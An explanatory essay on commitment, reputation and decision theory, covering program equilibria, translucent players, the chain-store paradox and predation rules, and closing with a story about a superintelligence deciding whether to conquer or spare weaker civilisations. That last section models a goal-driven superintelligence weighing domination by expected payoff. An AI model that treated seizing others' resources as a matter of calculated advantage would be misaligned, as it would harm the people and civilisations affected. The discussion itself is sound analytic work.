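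Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument applies only to one person joining a population of rule-followers. The same figures are less encouraging when two people each choose a disposition while thinking about what the other will choose. If p is more than twice q, being constrained is the best reply to a constrained neighbour. But being straightforward is always the best reply to a straightforward neighbour, since a constrained person can only lose by meeting him. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, so that each should go after the stag only if the other will. If a person thinks the neighbour is as likely to be constrained as not, p must again be more than three times q for constraint to be the better choice.

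### Why not raid once the neighbour trusts you?

Suppose Fay has recognised a constrained neighbour and is certain he will keep his men at home. She could now get 1 by raiding but only 2/3 by refraining. Dora objects that Gauthier has shown only that the disposition to refrain is worth having, not that refraining tonight is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the same doubt about players who can see each other's intentions: why should either expect the other to carry out an intention when there is something to gain by ignoring it?

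Gauthier replies that a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that is rational to have. He also points out that anyone who would raid at this stage was never a constrained maximiser, and a neighbour who could read her would have seen that. Dora accepts the point about the neighbour, which explains why people like Fay prosper. She rejects the principle about rational choice, as she rejected the similar one Gauthier used to argue for drinking the toxin.

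Fay can refrain without settling this disagreement, as long as Dora's argument doesn't change her mind. If it might, she is less constrained than she looks, and her neighbour should trust her less.

### Programs that read each other

A neighbour can misread a disposition, and its owner may lose it. The villages could avoid both risks by handing their decisions to computer programs that can read each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file, which other programs can read and compare with their own text. His example is about two programmers who decide whether to let others use their disk space. For the villages, his program would come to two lines:

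If the other program's text is the same as this one's, refrain.

Otherwise, raid.

If both villages submit this program, the texts match and each village gets 2/3. If the neighbour submits anything else, the texts differ, Dora's program raids, and he gets at most 1/3. Neither village can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

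Dora would submit this program if she expected her neighbour to do the same. Her choice of program affects what his program does, so CDT recommends submitting it, and she doesn't have to change her mind about raiding. Unlike Anna's locked weapons, the program protects her, because it refrains only if the neighbour has bound himself in the same way. She must submit it before the programs run, and the text that his program reads must be the text that runs. If she could secretly replace her program afterwards, she would switch to one that always raids.

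Visible code makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always raid are in equilibrium too. Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any achievable set of results in which each player gets at least what the others could hold them to, which is 1/3 here. Some of these results are very unequal. For example, both villages might submit a program under which the western village always refrains and the eastern one raids on two nights out of five, chosen at random. The west averages 0.4 and the east 0.8. Under this program, each village raids the other if it submits a different text, so the west would get at most 1/3 by switching.

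If the two texts differ by even a stray space, both villages will raid. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead use programs that search for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. A program that refrains if it can prove that the other will refrain doesn't need the other's text to match its own, and a program that raids can't exploit it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, ensures that two such programs find their proofs, even though each proof is about a program that is itself searching for one.

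A program could also run the other village's program to see what it does. Two programs that did only this would never finish, because each would have to run the other running itself, and so on. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that refrains outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. Two such programs eventually stop, and both refrain. If the probability is 1%, a village that always raids gets 0.34 on average against this program, hardly more than the 1/3 it would get from mutual raiding. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to a much wider range of equilibria.

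Peter Danielson, a philosopher who designed programs for this game, found two that do well against many opponents. They differ against a village that refrains whatever anyone else does. One approximates Gauthier's constrained maximiser, so it refrains too and gets 2/3. The other, which Danielson calls reciprocal cooperation, refrains only if its restraint affects what the other village does, so it raids and gets 1. Emil, who follows FDT, would also raid, because this village's restraint doesn't depend on his rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one lesson of such work may be that transparent agents do better with irrevocable rules of action than by following whatever intentions they have when they act.

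### Believing that a raid would be noticed

Carl has no such program and no special disposition. He refrains because he thinks that if he ordered a raid, the neighbour would find out in time and raid him too. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study beliefs of this kind. In their example, two firms are deciding whether to sue each other. Each must first discuss the decision with its board, and the other may hear of it and change its own plans. Halpern and Pass call a player translucent if others may notice a change of plan, whereas Gauthier used the word for people whose dispositions others can partly see.

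Let α be the probability, in Carl's opinion, that the neighbour would detect a switch to raiding and respond with a raid. If Carl is sure that the neighbour will otherwise refrain, he compares:

Refrain: 2/3

Switch to raiding: (1 − α) × 1 + α × 1/3 = 1 − 2α/3

Refraining is better if α is greater than 1/2. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, give a more general condition for people who aren't sure that the other side will refrain. If β is the probability that it will, b is what one side's restraint is worth to the other, and c is what restraint costs, a player should refrain when

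αβb > c

Here b is 2/3 and c is 1/3, so αβ must exceed 1/2. If Carl thinks the neighbour is 80% likely to refrain, he needs α above 0.625. If he thinks the chance is 50% or less, even certain detection would not be enough.

As with the trapdoor, Carl can follow CDT and still refrain, because he thinks his choice would affect what the neighbour does. The neighbour doesn't need to know what Carl believes. Capraro and Halpern stress that this result depends only on the player's own beliefs, not on what the other player would really do. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, similarly suggests that people who sincerely think of themselves as an open book are less likely to betray others, whether or not they are right. He adds that people without this belief could sign a contract to act as if they had it. They would then be bound, like Anna, without having to believe anything about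 being seen.

Such beliefs can survive even if each player is rational and believes that the others would stay rational whatever he did. Halpern and Pass show that these players may choose any action unless its best result is worse than the worst result of some alternative. The test is then repeated on the actions that remain. Refraining passes because it can bring 2/3, while raiding can bring as little as 1/3. Raiding passes too, so the theory can explain restraint but doesn't predict it until somebody specifies what the players believe.

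Capraro and Halpern think these beliefs help explain why people cooperate with strangers in anonymous experiments. In daily life others often notice a change of plan, and people may carry this expectation into a laboratory where it is false. Other researchers have found that liars overestimate how easily people can detect their lies. Capraro and Halpern also point to an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% when they didn't. On the translucency account, a person who knows the other's choice no longer has a reason to fear a response.

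Ben would behave the same way, though. He refrains while his own choice is evidence about his neighbour's, and raids once he knows what the neighbour has chosen. So the experiment doesn't show whether the participants reasoned like Carl or like Ben. An experimenter could distinguish the two kinds of reasoning by convincing people that the other player can't notice a change of plan, without revealing what that player has chosen. Carl would then raid, while Ben would still refrain. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that several factors probably contribute to cooperation, and that experimenters had not yet tested whether people think they are translucent in these games.

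### When nobody could detect a raid

Suppose Anna has handed her decision to the two-line program. Fay, Carl and Anna each learn that the neighbour cannot find out what they are like, what they have submitted or what they are planning. This news affects the three of them differently, and for some of them it matters whether they hear it before anyone has settled anything or only after the neighbour has irrevocably decided to refrain.

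| | Learns it before anything is settled | Learns it after the neighbour has settled on refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fay, a constrained maximiser | Raids | Refrains |
| Anna, bound by her program | Doesn't submit it, and raids | Refrains |
| Carl, who expected detection | Raids | Raids |

If Fay hears the news early, she realises that even a constrained neighbour could not recognise her and would raid, so she is disposed to raid as well. If she hears it late, she knows that the neighbour is going to refrain, which is enough for her to refrain too. If no program could read another, Anna would not submit one that refrains only against a copy of itself. Once she has submitted it and the texts have matched, she may wish that she could raid, but the program will keep her men at home.

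Carl raids in both cases, since his only reason for refraining was that α was above 1/2, and α is now zero. Ben's choices are the reverse of Fay's. If he hears the news early, he still refrains, because he thought only that the two of them would probably act alike, and never that the neighbour would notice anything. If he hears that the neighbour has already settled on refraining, he raids.

A neighbour who depends on Carl's restraint has to keep him believing that somebody is watching, which may be easy. In several experiments that Capraro and Halpern mention, people littered less or gave more to a common fund after seeing a picture of eyes.

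## Driving rivals out of a market: commitment against reputation

Unlike the two villages, which choose once and at the same moment, a firm that dominates many markets meets its rivals one after another, and each rival can see how the firm treated the earlier ones. Economists call it predation when such a firm accepts losses, usually by slashing its prices, to drive a rival out or discourage others from entering. The firm needs rivals to expect a fight, so it can bind itself to fight them or try to build a reputation for fighting.

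### Twenty towns

Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, imagined a chain with a shop in each of 20 towns. Each town has one possible rival. The rivals decide in turn whether to enter the market, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. When one enters, the chain either tolerates it or starts a price war. The results in each town are:

| | Chain gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
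| Rival enters, chain tolerates it | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Dora owns the chain. If the twentieth rival enters, she gets 2 by tolerating it and 0 by fighting, and no rivals remain to deter. She will tolerate it, so it enters. In the nineteenth town, a price war would cost her 2 and would not keep out the twentieth rival, which will enter anyway. So she tolerates the nineteenth rival too, and it enters. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to the eighteenth town and every town before it. All 20 rivals enter, Dora tolerates them all, and she earns 40.

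If she could bind herself by contract to fight every entrant, and all the rivals knew it, they would stay out and she would earn 100 without fighting. The contract is worth 60 to her before the first rival decides, and 3 less for each town she has already shared. It can be worth signing even when a rival has just entered, because fighting that one costs 2 and each later rival she deters brings in 3. In the last town, it is worth signing only before the rival decides. If the contract were secret, all 20 rivals would enter, and she would have to fight them all and earn nothing.

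Selten accepted the logic of the induction but doubted that people would behave that way. He also described a deterrence theory, in which the chain fights anyone who enters the first 17 towns and tolerates rivals in the last three. If the first 17 rivals stay out, the chain earns 91. Even if ten of them enter to test it, it earns 41, still more than the 40 it would earn under the induction. Selten (1974) called this conflict a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning" in an earlier working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox*, and suggested that explaining it would need a theory of limited rationality.

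The induction gives its strangest result when the chain departs from it. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a rival who has watched the chain fight every earlier entrant must still expect it to tolerate the next one. The rival was certain that the chain would never fight, and seeing it fight several times has not made the rival any less certain.

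Emil, who chooses by policy, would do better than Dora if the rivals could work out what rule he follows. A rule of fighting every entrant would keep them all out, and he would earn 100 without a contract. If a rival entered the twentieth town anyway, he would fight and lose 2 with nothing to gain, just as he leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem even when he can see the million. But shopkeepers who judge a chain only by its balance sheet would enter whatever his rule was, so he would have no reason to fight them.

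### A small doubt

Dora can also keep most of the rivals out without abandoning CDT or signing anything. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one thing in Selten's game: the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong". A strong chain does better by fighting an entrant than by tolerating it, perhaps because its owner enjoys fighting. Otherwise the chain is "weak", like Dora's. Only the owner knows which it is.

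A weak chain now has something to protect. If it ever tolerates an entrant, everybody learns that it is weak, and from then on Selten's induction applies and all the remaining rivals enter. If it fights, they can't rule out that it is strong. With Selten's payoffs, a rival that expects to be fought with a probability of more than one half should stay out. Kreps and Wilson show that when n towns remain, counting the present one, a rival stays out if it thinks the chance that the chain is strong exceeds

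(1/2)ⁿ

When only the last town remains, the chance has to be above a half. When ten towns remain, it only has to be above 1 in 1,024, and for the first of 20 rivals, above about one in a million.

Suppose the rivals begin with a one in ten chance that the chain is strong. The first 16 stay out because they know that even a weak chain would certainly fight them. The seventeenth expects a fight with a probability of 0.8, so it stays out too. The eighteenth enters. If the chain is weak, it fights this rival with a probability of one third, so the overall chance of a fight is

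0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4

which is low enough to make entering worthwhile. If the chain does fight, the nineteenth rival revises its opinion. A strong chain would have fought for certain, so the chance that this chain is strong is now 0.1/0.4, or a quarter. That is exactly the threshold with two towns left, so the nineteenth rival could reasonably go either way. In equilibrium it stays out two times in three. This makes the weak chain indifferent about the fight in the eighteenth town, because the fight costs 2 and brings in 3 with a probability of two thirds.

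| | Rivals certain to stay out | Weak chain expects to earn |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody knows the chain is weak | None | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance that it is strong | The first 11 | 73 |
| 1 in 10 chance that it is strong | The first 17 | 91 |
| Chain bound to fight, and all know it | All 20 | 100 |

The third figure happens to match the one Selten gave for his deterrence theory. But Kreps and Wilson's formula implies that Dora would tolerate the first entrant if she cared too little about later towns, valuing earnings in each town at less than 40% of earnings in the one before.

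A reputation and a binding commitment lead to different behavior in the last town. If Anna has bound her chain to fight, she will fight the twentieth rival as readily as the first. Dora will tolerate the twentieth, because by then she has no use for her reputation. She was free to tolerate the earlier rivals too, and fought, or was ready to, only because it was profitable.

### What the rivals believe

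The rivals stay out because they believe a counterfactual, that the chain would fight if they entered. Unlike Carl's belief in the trapdoor, theirs is true, since Dora would fight any of the first 16. Each rival may be 90% sure that she would hate fighting and still be certain that she would do it, to stop the next rival from finding out that she hates it.

Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that deterrence can survive even if every rival knows that Dora is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Dora would then fight an entrant to look strong to the others, and a rival who understands this stays out. Selten's induction requires the chain's weakness to be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on, and few real markets meet that condition.

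In Milgrom and Roberts's version, every chain that chooses its actions for profit loses money by fighting in any single town. The rivals' doubt is instead about whether the chain chooses this way. They allow a small probability that it follows a simple rule, either always fighting or always tolerating, so its past behaviour is a guide to its future behaviour. The results are much the same. As the rivals' doubts shrink towards zero, the probability that the chain fights also goes to zero, but the probability that fear of a fight keeps rivals out does not. A lack of price wars is therefore poor evidence that nobody is being deterred. Milgrom and Roberts mention two likely cases of firms fighting to impress others, which are the shipping lines that sent out "fighting ships" against newcomers in the early twentieth century and IBM's response to firms that sold equipment for use with its computers.

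In 1994, Jung, Kagel and Levin ran the chain-store game in the laboratory with two kinds of chain, one that lost money by fighting entrants and one that didn't. Players who lost money by fighting still often fought early entrants. The reputation models predict this, but players who resented the entry might have done the same.

Rivals can have reputations too. Kreps and Wilson consider one rival that can enter repeatedly and may itself be strong, meaning that it profits from entering even when the chain fights. A weak rival then has a reason to keep entering so as to look strong, and a weak chain has a reason to keep fighting. Each loses money every round and hopes that the other will give in first. If each town has a different rival, each rival has much less reason to pretend to be strong, because it will never use the reputation it earns.

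All this depends on an initial doubt that the theory doesn't explain. Kreps and Wilson suspect that the right small doubt could produce almost any behaviour in a long game, and they add that game theory provides no way to choose it. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had recommended a more direct approach, in which each player puts a probability on every later move and works backwards. Kreps and Wilson object that this assumes the rivals' behaviour. Their own approach makes an assumption about the rivals' information, which seems easier to defend, but if the rivals have no initial doubt, Selten's result still applies.

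Even when rivals are unsure whether the chain is strong or weak, Kreps and Wilson need to restrict what rivals infer from a fight. Suppose there are two towns and a two in three chance that the chain is strong. In one equilibrium, strong and weak chains both tolerate the first entrant, because the second rival would take a fight as a sign of weakness and enter. Kreps and Wilson dismiss this equilibrium as not very sensible, and consider only beliefs on which fighting never makes a chain look weaker.

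Reputation also reduces what a commitment has to achieve. Other economists had suggested that a monopolist could make fighting the profitable response to entry by building more factories than it needs, or a larger sales network, before a rival enters. Kreps and Wilson point out that when the firm will meet many rivals, such measures only have to make a fight possible, and perhaps make rivals think it more likely to be profitable.

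### Commitments that others see imperfectly

Schelling's house buyer gained nothing from a bet the seller didn't know about. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that a buyer may gain nothing even from a bet the seller very probably knows about, if the seller can't see it for himself.

Suppose there is one town and one rival, and binding herself to fight costs Dora 1 in legal fees. If the rival can see whether she has signed, she signs, he stays out, and she earns 4 instead of 2. Now suppose he has to rely on a report that is right 99% of the time. If he is sure she will sign, he will treat any report that she hasn't as a mistake and stay out, so she can save the fee by not signing. If he is sure she won't sign, he will treat a report that she has as a mistake and enter. The only equilibrium in which neither of them chooses at random is therefore the one where she doesn't sign and he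 enters regardless of the report, and this is still true if the report is right 99.99% of the time.

If Dora and the rival may choose at random, there are other equilibria. In one, Dora signs 99 times in 100. A report that she hasn't signed is then as likely to be false as true, so a rival who hears it does equally well by entering or staying out. If he stays out after about 66% of such reports, and always when he hears that she has signed, she does equally well by signing or not signing. Her expected payoff is 3.98, almost as much as she would get from a commitment he could see perfectly. In another random equilibrium, she hardly ever signs and earns little more than 2.

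Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens published a reply to Bagwell in 1997. They developed a principle for choosing between the equilibria of such games, and it selects the random one, in which the commitment keeps its value. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), discussing an earlier version in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, call the principle unusual. It rejects an equilibrium in which each player would definitely lose by changing course, and selects one in which Dora has no reason to sign exactly 99 times in 100, since she would do just as well with any other proportion.

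Bagwell's argument also depends on the rival being completely sure what Dora will do, so that no report can change his mind. A little doubt restores the value of the commitment here too. Suppose one chain owner in 20 would never sign such a contract, whatever the gain, and all the others sign. A report of no contract is now about five times as likely to be true as mistaken, so the rival enters when he hears it and stays out when he hears the opposite. Dora expects 3.95 if she signs and 2.03 if she doesn't, so she signs, and nobody has to choose at random. Since real rivals are seldom certain about the people they deal with, Bagwell's result seems more useful as a warning about a common assumption in economic models than as a reason to give up on commitments that others see imperfectly.

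Milgrom and Roberts had suggested that a chain might be predisposed to fight because it had committed itself to fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter returned to the 20-town problem and asked whether a chain that could make such a commitment would choose to. In their model, there is a small chance that the chain can fix its response in every town at the start. The rivals see a slightly unreliable report of its plan.

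Suppose the bound chain plans to fight in some towns, and consider the last of them. Everybody knows that no chain will fight after that, so an unbound chain has nothing to gain by fighting there and tolerates the entrant. In the earlier towns, the unbound chain has acted exactly as the bound one would, so the rivals have learned nothing about which they are facing. They still think it is probably unbound, so the rival in this town enters. The bound chain would therefore have done better to plan to tolerate that rival. The same reasoning then rules out the fight before it, and so on until the plan contains no fights. All the rivals enter, and neither kind of chain ever fights them.

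So the kind of chain the rivals have in mind matters a great deal. A chain that enjoys fighting will fight even in the twentieth town, and the chance of meeting one can deter the first 17 rivals. A chain that binds itself only to make money has to choose where to fight, and it has little reason to choose a town where no rivals are left to deter. The result is a little less bleak for Dora than it looks, because Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out plans that leave some responses to chance, and they acknowledge that allowing them might restore equilibria in which commitment is profitable.

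### Binding a dominant firm not to prey

So far, the chain has wanted to look ready to fight. The public may instead want it to commit to not preying on its rivals. Dora has no reason to offer that commitment, so someone else has to impose it on the chain. Rey, Spiegel and Stahl (2025), in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, find that the dominant firm prefers predation whenever both predation and tolerance are possible equilibria.

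A ban is hard to enforce because a price cut meant to ruin a rival looks much like ordinary competition. Courts in the United States and Europe have therefore tended to ask whether prices were below cost. In the late 1990s, American Airlines cut fares between Kansas City and Dallas by more than a quarter and added flights, driving Vanguard Airlines off the route. The Department of Justice sued but lost because the fares were still above cost.

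In 1979 the economist William Baumol proposed that a dominant firm should be free to cut its prices as far as it likes when a rival appears, but not to raise them again if the rival leaves. He wanted this restriction to be nearly permanent. Applying the rule doesn't require anyone to measure costs or guess at motives. A predator loses money during the price war and expects to recover it afterwards by charging monopoly prices, which the rule prevents. The rule has to be in force, and the firm has to know about it, before the firm cuts its prices. Otherwise it would keep prices low for customers but come too late to save the rival.

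Rey and colleagues study such rules in a model with a single market that lasts forever. When the dominant firm is alone, a new rival may appear and decide whether to enter. If the rival enters, the dominant firm decides each period whether to prey on it, and the rival decides whether to stay.

An example based on Selten's numbers shows how this works. The firm earns 5 a year when alone, 2 when it shares the market and 0 when it preys, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before. Compared with staying out, a rival gains 1 a year if the firm tolerates it and loses 1 a year if the firm preys on it. Opening costs the rival 3, and it has one peaceful year before the firm can react.

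A rival that expects the firm to attack stays out, because one good year won't cover the cost of opening. If it did enter, it would leave as soon as the firm attacked, so attacking would be profitable. A rival that expects the firm to tolerate it enters. If the firm then attacked for a year, the rival would stay and wait for better times, and the firm would lose 2 without driving it out. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, even though nobody doubts what kind of firm the rival faces.

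Under Baumol's rule, a firm that cuts its prices to drive out a rival has to keep them down after the rival leaves. Without the rule, preying for a year costs the firm 2 and gains it 3 in every later year, which is worth 27 to it today. If it has to keep its prices down for eight more years, its losses come to about 12.3 and its later gains to only 11.6, so it won't attack. Rivals can work this out, so they enter. A seven-year freeze would be too short to deter the firm. The required length depends on how patient the firm is and how soon a new rival would enter and end its monopoly.

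The rule would help the robbed shopkeeper less if the shop were in one of Dora's 20 towns. Dora gains from a price war in the other towns, where the example keeps rivals away. If the freeze covers only the town where she fought, she pays more to set the example but still collects the benefit everywhere else. Rey and colleagues consider only one market, so they leave this out.

A different rule, from economists Oliver Williamson and Aaron Edlin, restricts what the firm can do when a rival arrives. Edlin suggested that if a newcomer charges 20% less than a monopolist, the monopolist should have to hold its own prices steady for 12 to 18 months. This gives rivals time to recover the cost of opening. In the example, three protected years after the first would be enough, even if the firm drove the rival out as soon as they ended. The rule makes entry safer but doesn't make predation less profitable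 once the protection ends, whereas Baumol's rule directly reduces that profit.

Rey and colleagues don't think the law should always try to stop predation. Customers enjoy low prices while it lasts. If new rivals keep appearing, are cheap to set up and are driven out by very low prices each time, customers may do better than under steady competition. In that case, the best version of Baumol's rule is the longest freeze that still leaves predation barely profitable for the firm, because this prolongs the low prices. The same rule can therefore prevent predation or prolong it, depending on the length of the freeze. But if rivals are so afraid of an attack that they never enter, customers get no low prices, and it is better to stop the firm from preying.

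Rey and colleagues summarise a 2019 laboratory experiment in which Edlin and several colleagues tested the rules. One player had the market alone for the first of four periods, and a second player with higher costs could enter after that. A ban on prices below cost changed little, as one would expect where the stronger firm can win a price war without selling at a loss. The other two rules both encouraged entry. After a rival entered, dominant players charged more under Baumol's rule than with no rule, which fits the idea that people hesitate to make a price cut they may be unable to reverse.

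Under Edlin's rule, incumbents cut their prices before anyone had entered, so that they wouldn't be stuck with high prices if a rival came. Customers did best under this rule and nearly as well under Baumol's. But when the experimenters also counted the firms' profits, Edlin's rule did worst, and Baumol's did about as well as having no rule.

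## Sparing weaker civilisations

In *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*, a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, a party decides whether to prey on others without knowing if it is strong or weak, whereas a chain with shops in 20 towns knows that it is stronger than each rival it meets.

9-tsiak is a superintelligence, a machine that thinks far better than the creatures who built it. It wakes near the centre of the galaxy more than two billion years ago with a single goal from its makers, to increase a variable called A. Within milliseconds it reasons that the universe is old, so it is almost certainly not the first of its kind. A superintelligence only a few days older would have an unbeatable lead and would probably want to get rid of it. 9-tsiak therefore models the oldest superintelligence in the universe, which it fears most, and tries to negotiate a surrender with the model.

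The model, Older Brother, involves two commitments. The first is about superintelligences that already exist. When two of them meet, the stronger will protect the weaker as long as this isn't too inconvenient. They may adopt an average of their two sets of goals, or the stronger may leave the weaker alone in its own star system. 9-tsiak promises this only to superintelligences that have made the same commitment.

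The second is about living civilisations that might one day build a superintelligence. 9-tsiak must leave them alone and hide its engineering from them, so that it doesn't affect what they build. The story ends in 2114, when a man asks the superintelligence that looks after the Earth what happened to the aliens who should have arrived by now. It replies "I did", although it is only sixty years old.

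### When restraint pays

Suppose two civilisations are going to meet, and the stronger will be able to take everything the weaker has. Neither knows yet which it will be. For one of them, let

- p be the probability that it turns out to be the weaker,
- c be what sparing the other costs it if it is the stronger,
- s be what the other's mercy is worth to it if it is the weaker,
- r be the amount by which its own commitment to spare raises the probability that a stronger party spares it.

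Both c and s are fractions of what it would be worth to own everything. The civilisation loses c if it is the stronger, which has probability 1 − p. If it is the weaker, its commitment gives it an extra chance r of gaining s. An unconditional commitment, to spare the other side whatever that side would have done, therefore pays when

p × r × s > (1 − p) × c

Let s be 0.4 and c be 0.1. Mercy may well be worth more to the weaker party than it costs the stronger, since a home star can be everything to one and a speck on the map to the other. The r that a civilisation needs then depends on how likely it is to be the weaker:

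| Chance of being the weaker (p) | r must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 |

Since r can't be more than 1, the commitment is never worthwhile for a civilisation that has only a 10% chance of being the weaker one. Even if its restraint guaranteed that a stronger civilisation would spare it, it would gain 0.04 and lose 0.09.

9-tsiak's first commitment is cheaper because it is conditional. Suppose a share m of civilisations have made it, and the stronger party can always tell whether the weaker has. Joining them brings in s only when the stronger party is a member, and costs c only when the weaker party is. So m appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, leaving

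p × s > (1 − p) × c

At even odds, joining is worthwhile however few others have joined, although the benefit is small when few have. At p = 0.1, joining still isn't worthwhile.

### What makes a stronger party's mercy depend on one's own

Dora, Ben and Emil each govern a young civilisation, and none knows how strong the neighbours are. They might agree about p, s and c but disagree about r.

Dora, who follows CDT, considers only what her commitment would cause. If a stronger civilisation will inspect her before deciding what to do with her, committing beforehand could save her. If that civilisation settled its policy long ago or never inspects her, r is zero and she won't give up anything. 9-tsiak's conversation would give her no reason for restraint, because the real older superintelligence, if there is one, never learns of it.

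Ben, who follows EDT, also treats his commitment as evidence about others who think as he does. Suppose he thinks a stronger civilisation has a 70% chance of sparing him if he commits and a 30% chance if he doesn't. For him r is 0.4, which is enough at even odds. The LessWrong wiki entry *acausal trade* describes deals that rest on such predictions. They work only if both sides can predict each other and the weaker side can do something worthwhile for the stronger.

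That last condition seems to rule out mercy, since the stronger civilisation can simply take anything the weaker one has. In the story, the parties avoid this difficulty by settling terms before either knows which is stronger. At that stage, each can offer to show restraint if it turns out to be the stronger.

Emil, who chooses by policy, counts everything that depends on the rule he follows. If the stronger civilisation uses the same procedure, or has correctly worked out what his procedure recommends, r may be close to 1. If it reasons very differently and has never considered anyone like him, r is close to 0, and he will keep his fleet ready, as Dora does.

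9-tsiak has to guess how superintelligences in general think, because it is hard to know how a civilisation that nobody has seen makes its decisions. A reader, Naclador, asked how a model made billions of years ago near the centre of the galaxy could resemble a machine that humans will build. Two others replied that it doesn't have to resemble that machine in detail, because it represents a whole class of rational superintelligences. But a prediction about a class depends less on what any one member does. Emil can count it towards r only as far as he thinks the typical member reasons as he does.

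### Finding out that one is the strongest

Older Brother, the model that by definition stands for the oldest superintelligence, says, "I'm the oldest, but I don't believe that I am." When the oldest superintelligence woke, it would have had the same evidence as all the others. Knowing that only one of them could be first, it would have concluded that it probably wasn't. This belief would have been reasonable but false, and the oldest would have spent its first moments planning how to surrender to an older superintelligence that didn't exist.

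The civilisation might later search the galaxy and learn that it is the strongest. Its p then falls to zero, and so does the left-hand side of the inequality. It therefore loses its reason for restraint, which was that it was probably not the strongest.

Believing that a stronger party exists is not a sufficient reason to spare weaker ones. Somebody who expects the stronger party to crush her whatever she does might as well raid her neighbours while she can. To have a reason for restraint, she must also believe that it makes mercy more likely. Carl goes further and believes that an ancient fleet hides between the stars and destroys anyone who attacks a weaker world. He spares his neighbours, even though he knows he is stronger, until someone convinces him that there is no fleet.

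Anna has rebuilt her warships so that they can't fire on inhabited worlds. She regrets this when she finds out that she is the strongest, but the ships still won't fire. She had to rebuild them before she found out, because afterwards she would have had no reason to.

If Ben has only a plan to be merciful, he gives it up when he learns that no civilisation is stronger, because his choice can no longer be evidence that a stronger one will spare him. He may still keep to it if he cares about what happens in places he will never reach. Oesterheld argues that civilisations in distant parts of a very large universe can cooperate, because taking the others' values into account makes it more likely that they do the same. Ben's mercy towards a weak neighbour would then be evidence that strong civilisations elsewhere are merciful towards weak ones that share his values. The strong civilisations would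 be cooperating with one another, each looking after weak ones that matter to the rest.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, builds a mathematical model of such bargains. He notes that EDT, FDT and some versions of CDT, including Spohn's, all count this kind of evidence. His agents know their own type, meaning their values and circumstances, but are unsure about everyone else's. An agent benefits from a compromise when it expects to gain more from other types compromising than it loses from its own type doing so. Both amounts depend on how common the agent thinks those types are, and an agent certain that everybody else is of its own type has nobody to trade with.

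Emil spares his neighbours even if he cares only about his own galaxy. He judges the policy by what it was worth to him before he knew his rank, which was 0.15 at even odds with r = 1. Readers who discussed the story on a forum reached a similar conclusion. One doubted that the deal would protect a superintelligence's makers, because the superintelligence already knows that it came first on its planet. Another answered that it could have committed itself before learning this, and that a well-designed machine should keep any commitment it would have made if it had thought to. He also called a related case equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

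This case closely resembles counterfactual mugging, with finding out one's rank in place of the coin toss, c in place of the $100 and s in place of the $10,000. Like the loser of the toss, the strongest party gives up c and gets nothing back, so under Gauthier's test it could stop sparing weaker parties.

However, the agent in counterfactual mugging knows that the predictor keeps its word. If Emil had been the weaker one, his reward would have depended on another civilisation with its own reasons for taking his planets. The two cases are equivalent only if that civilisation would have spared him because of his rule, and r measures how likely this is. Someone could accept every argument for handing over the $100 and still think that, among civilisations that don't know each other, r is too small to justify sparing a weaker one.

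Under the story's rule about hiding, older superintelligences conceal their works from younger civilisations, so a new superintelligence that sees an empty sky learns little about its own rank. It may go on believing for a long time that something older exists, and so act with restraint whether or not it has precommitted.

### Even odds and linear values

In the comments on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a reader called aphyer pointed out that the bargain assumes diminishing returns. A machine that values every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001% chance of a universe full of them to the certainty of half a universe full.

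The model gives the same result. If the parties split everything equally, such a machine has c = 0.5 and s = 0.5. At even odds, r would have to exceed 1 for it to gain from restraint, so at best it breaks even, and only if its restraint guarantees the other's. Smaller concessions don't help, because a star is worth the same to the machine whether it gives the star up or keeps it, so c and s are always equal.

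The bargain is much better with diminishing returns. If value grows with the square root of what one owns, half the universe is worth about 0.71 of the whole. By sharing, the stronger party then loses 0.29 and the weaker gains 0.71, so r needs to exceed only 0.41. Treutlein finds that returns also determine how quickly the gains from such trades shrink as each side becomes less confident that agents of the other type exist. Under square-root returns, the gains shrink roughly with the square of that confidence. They shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster, as they do when value grows logarithmically.

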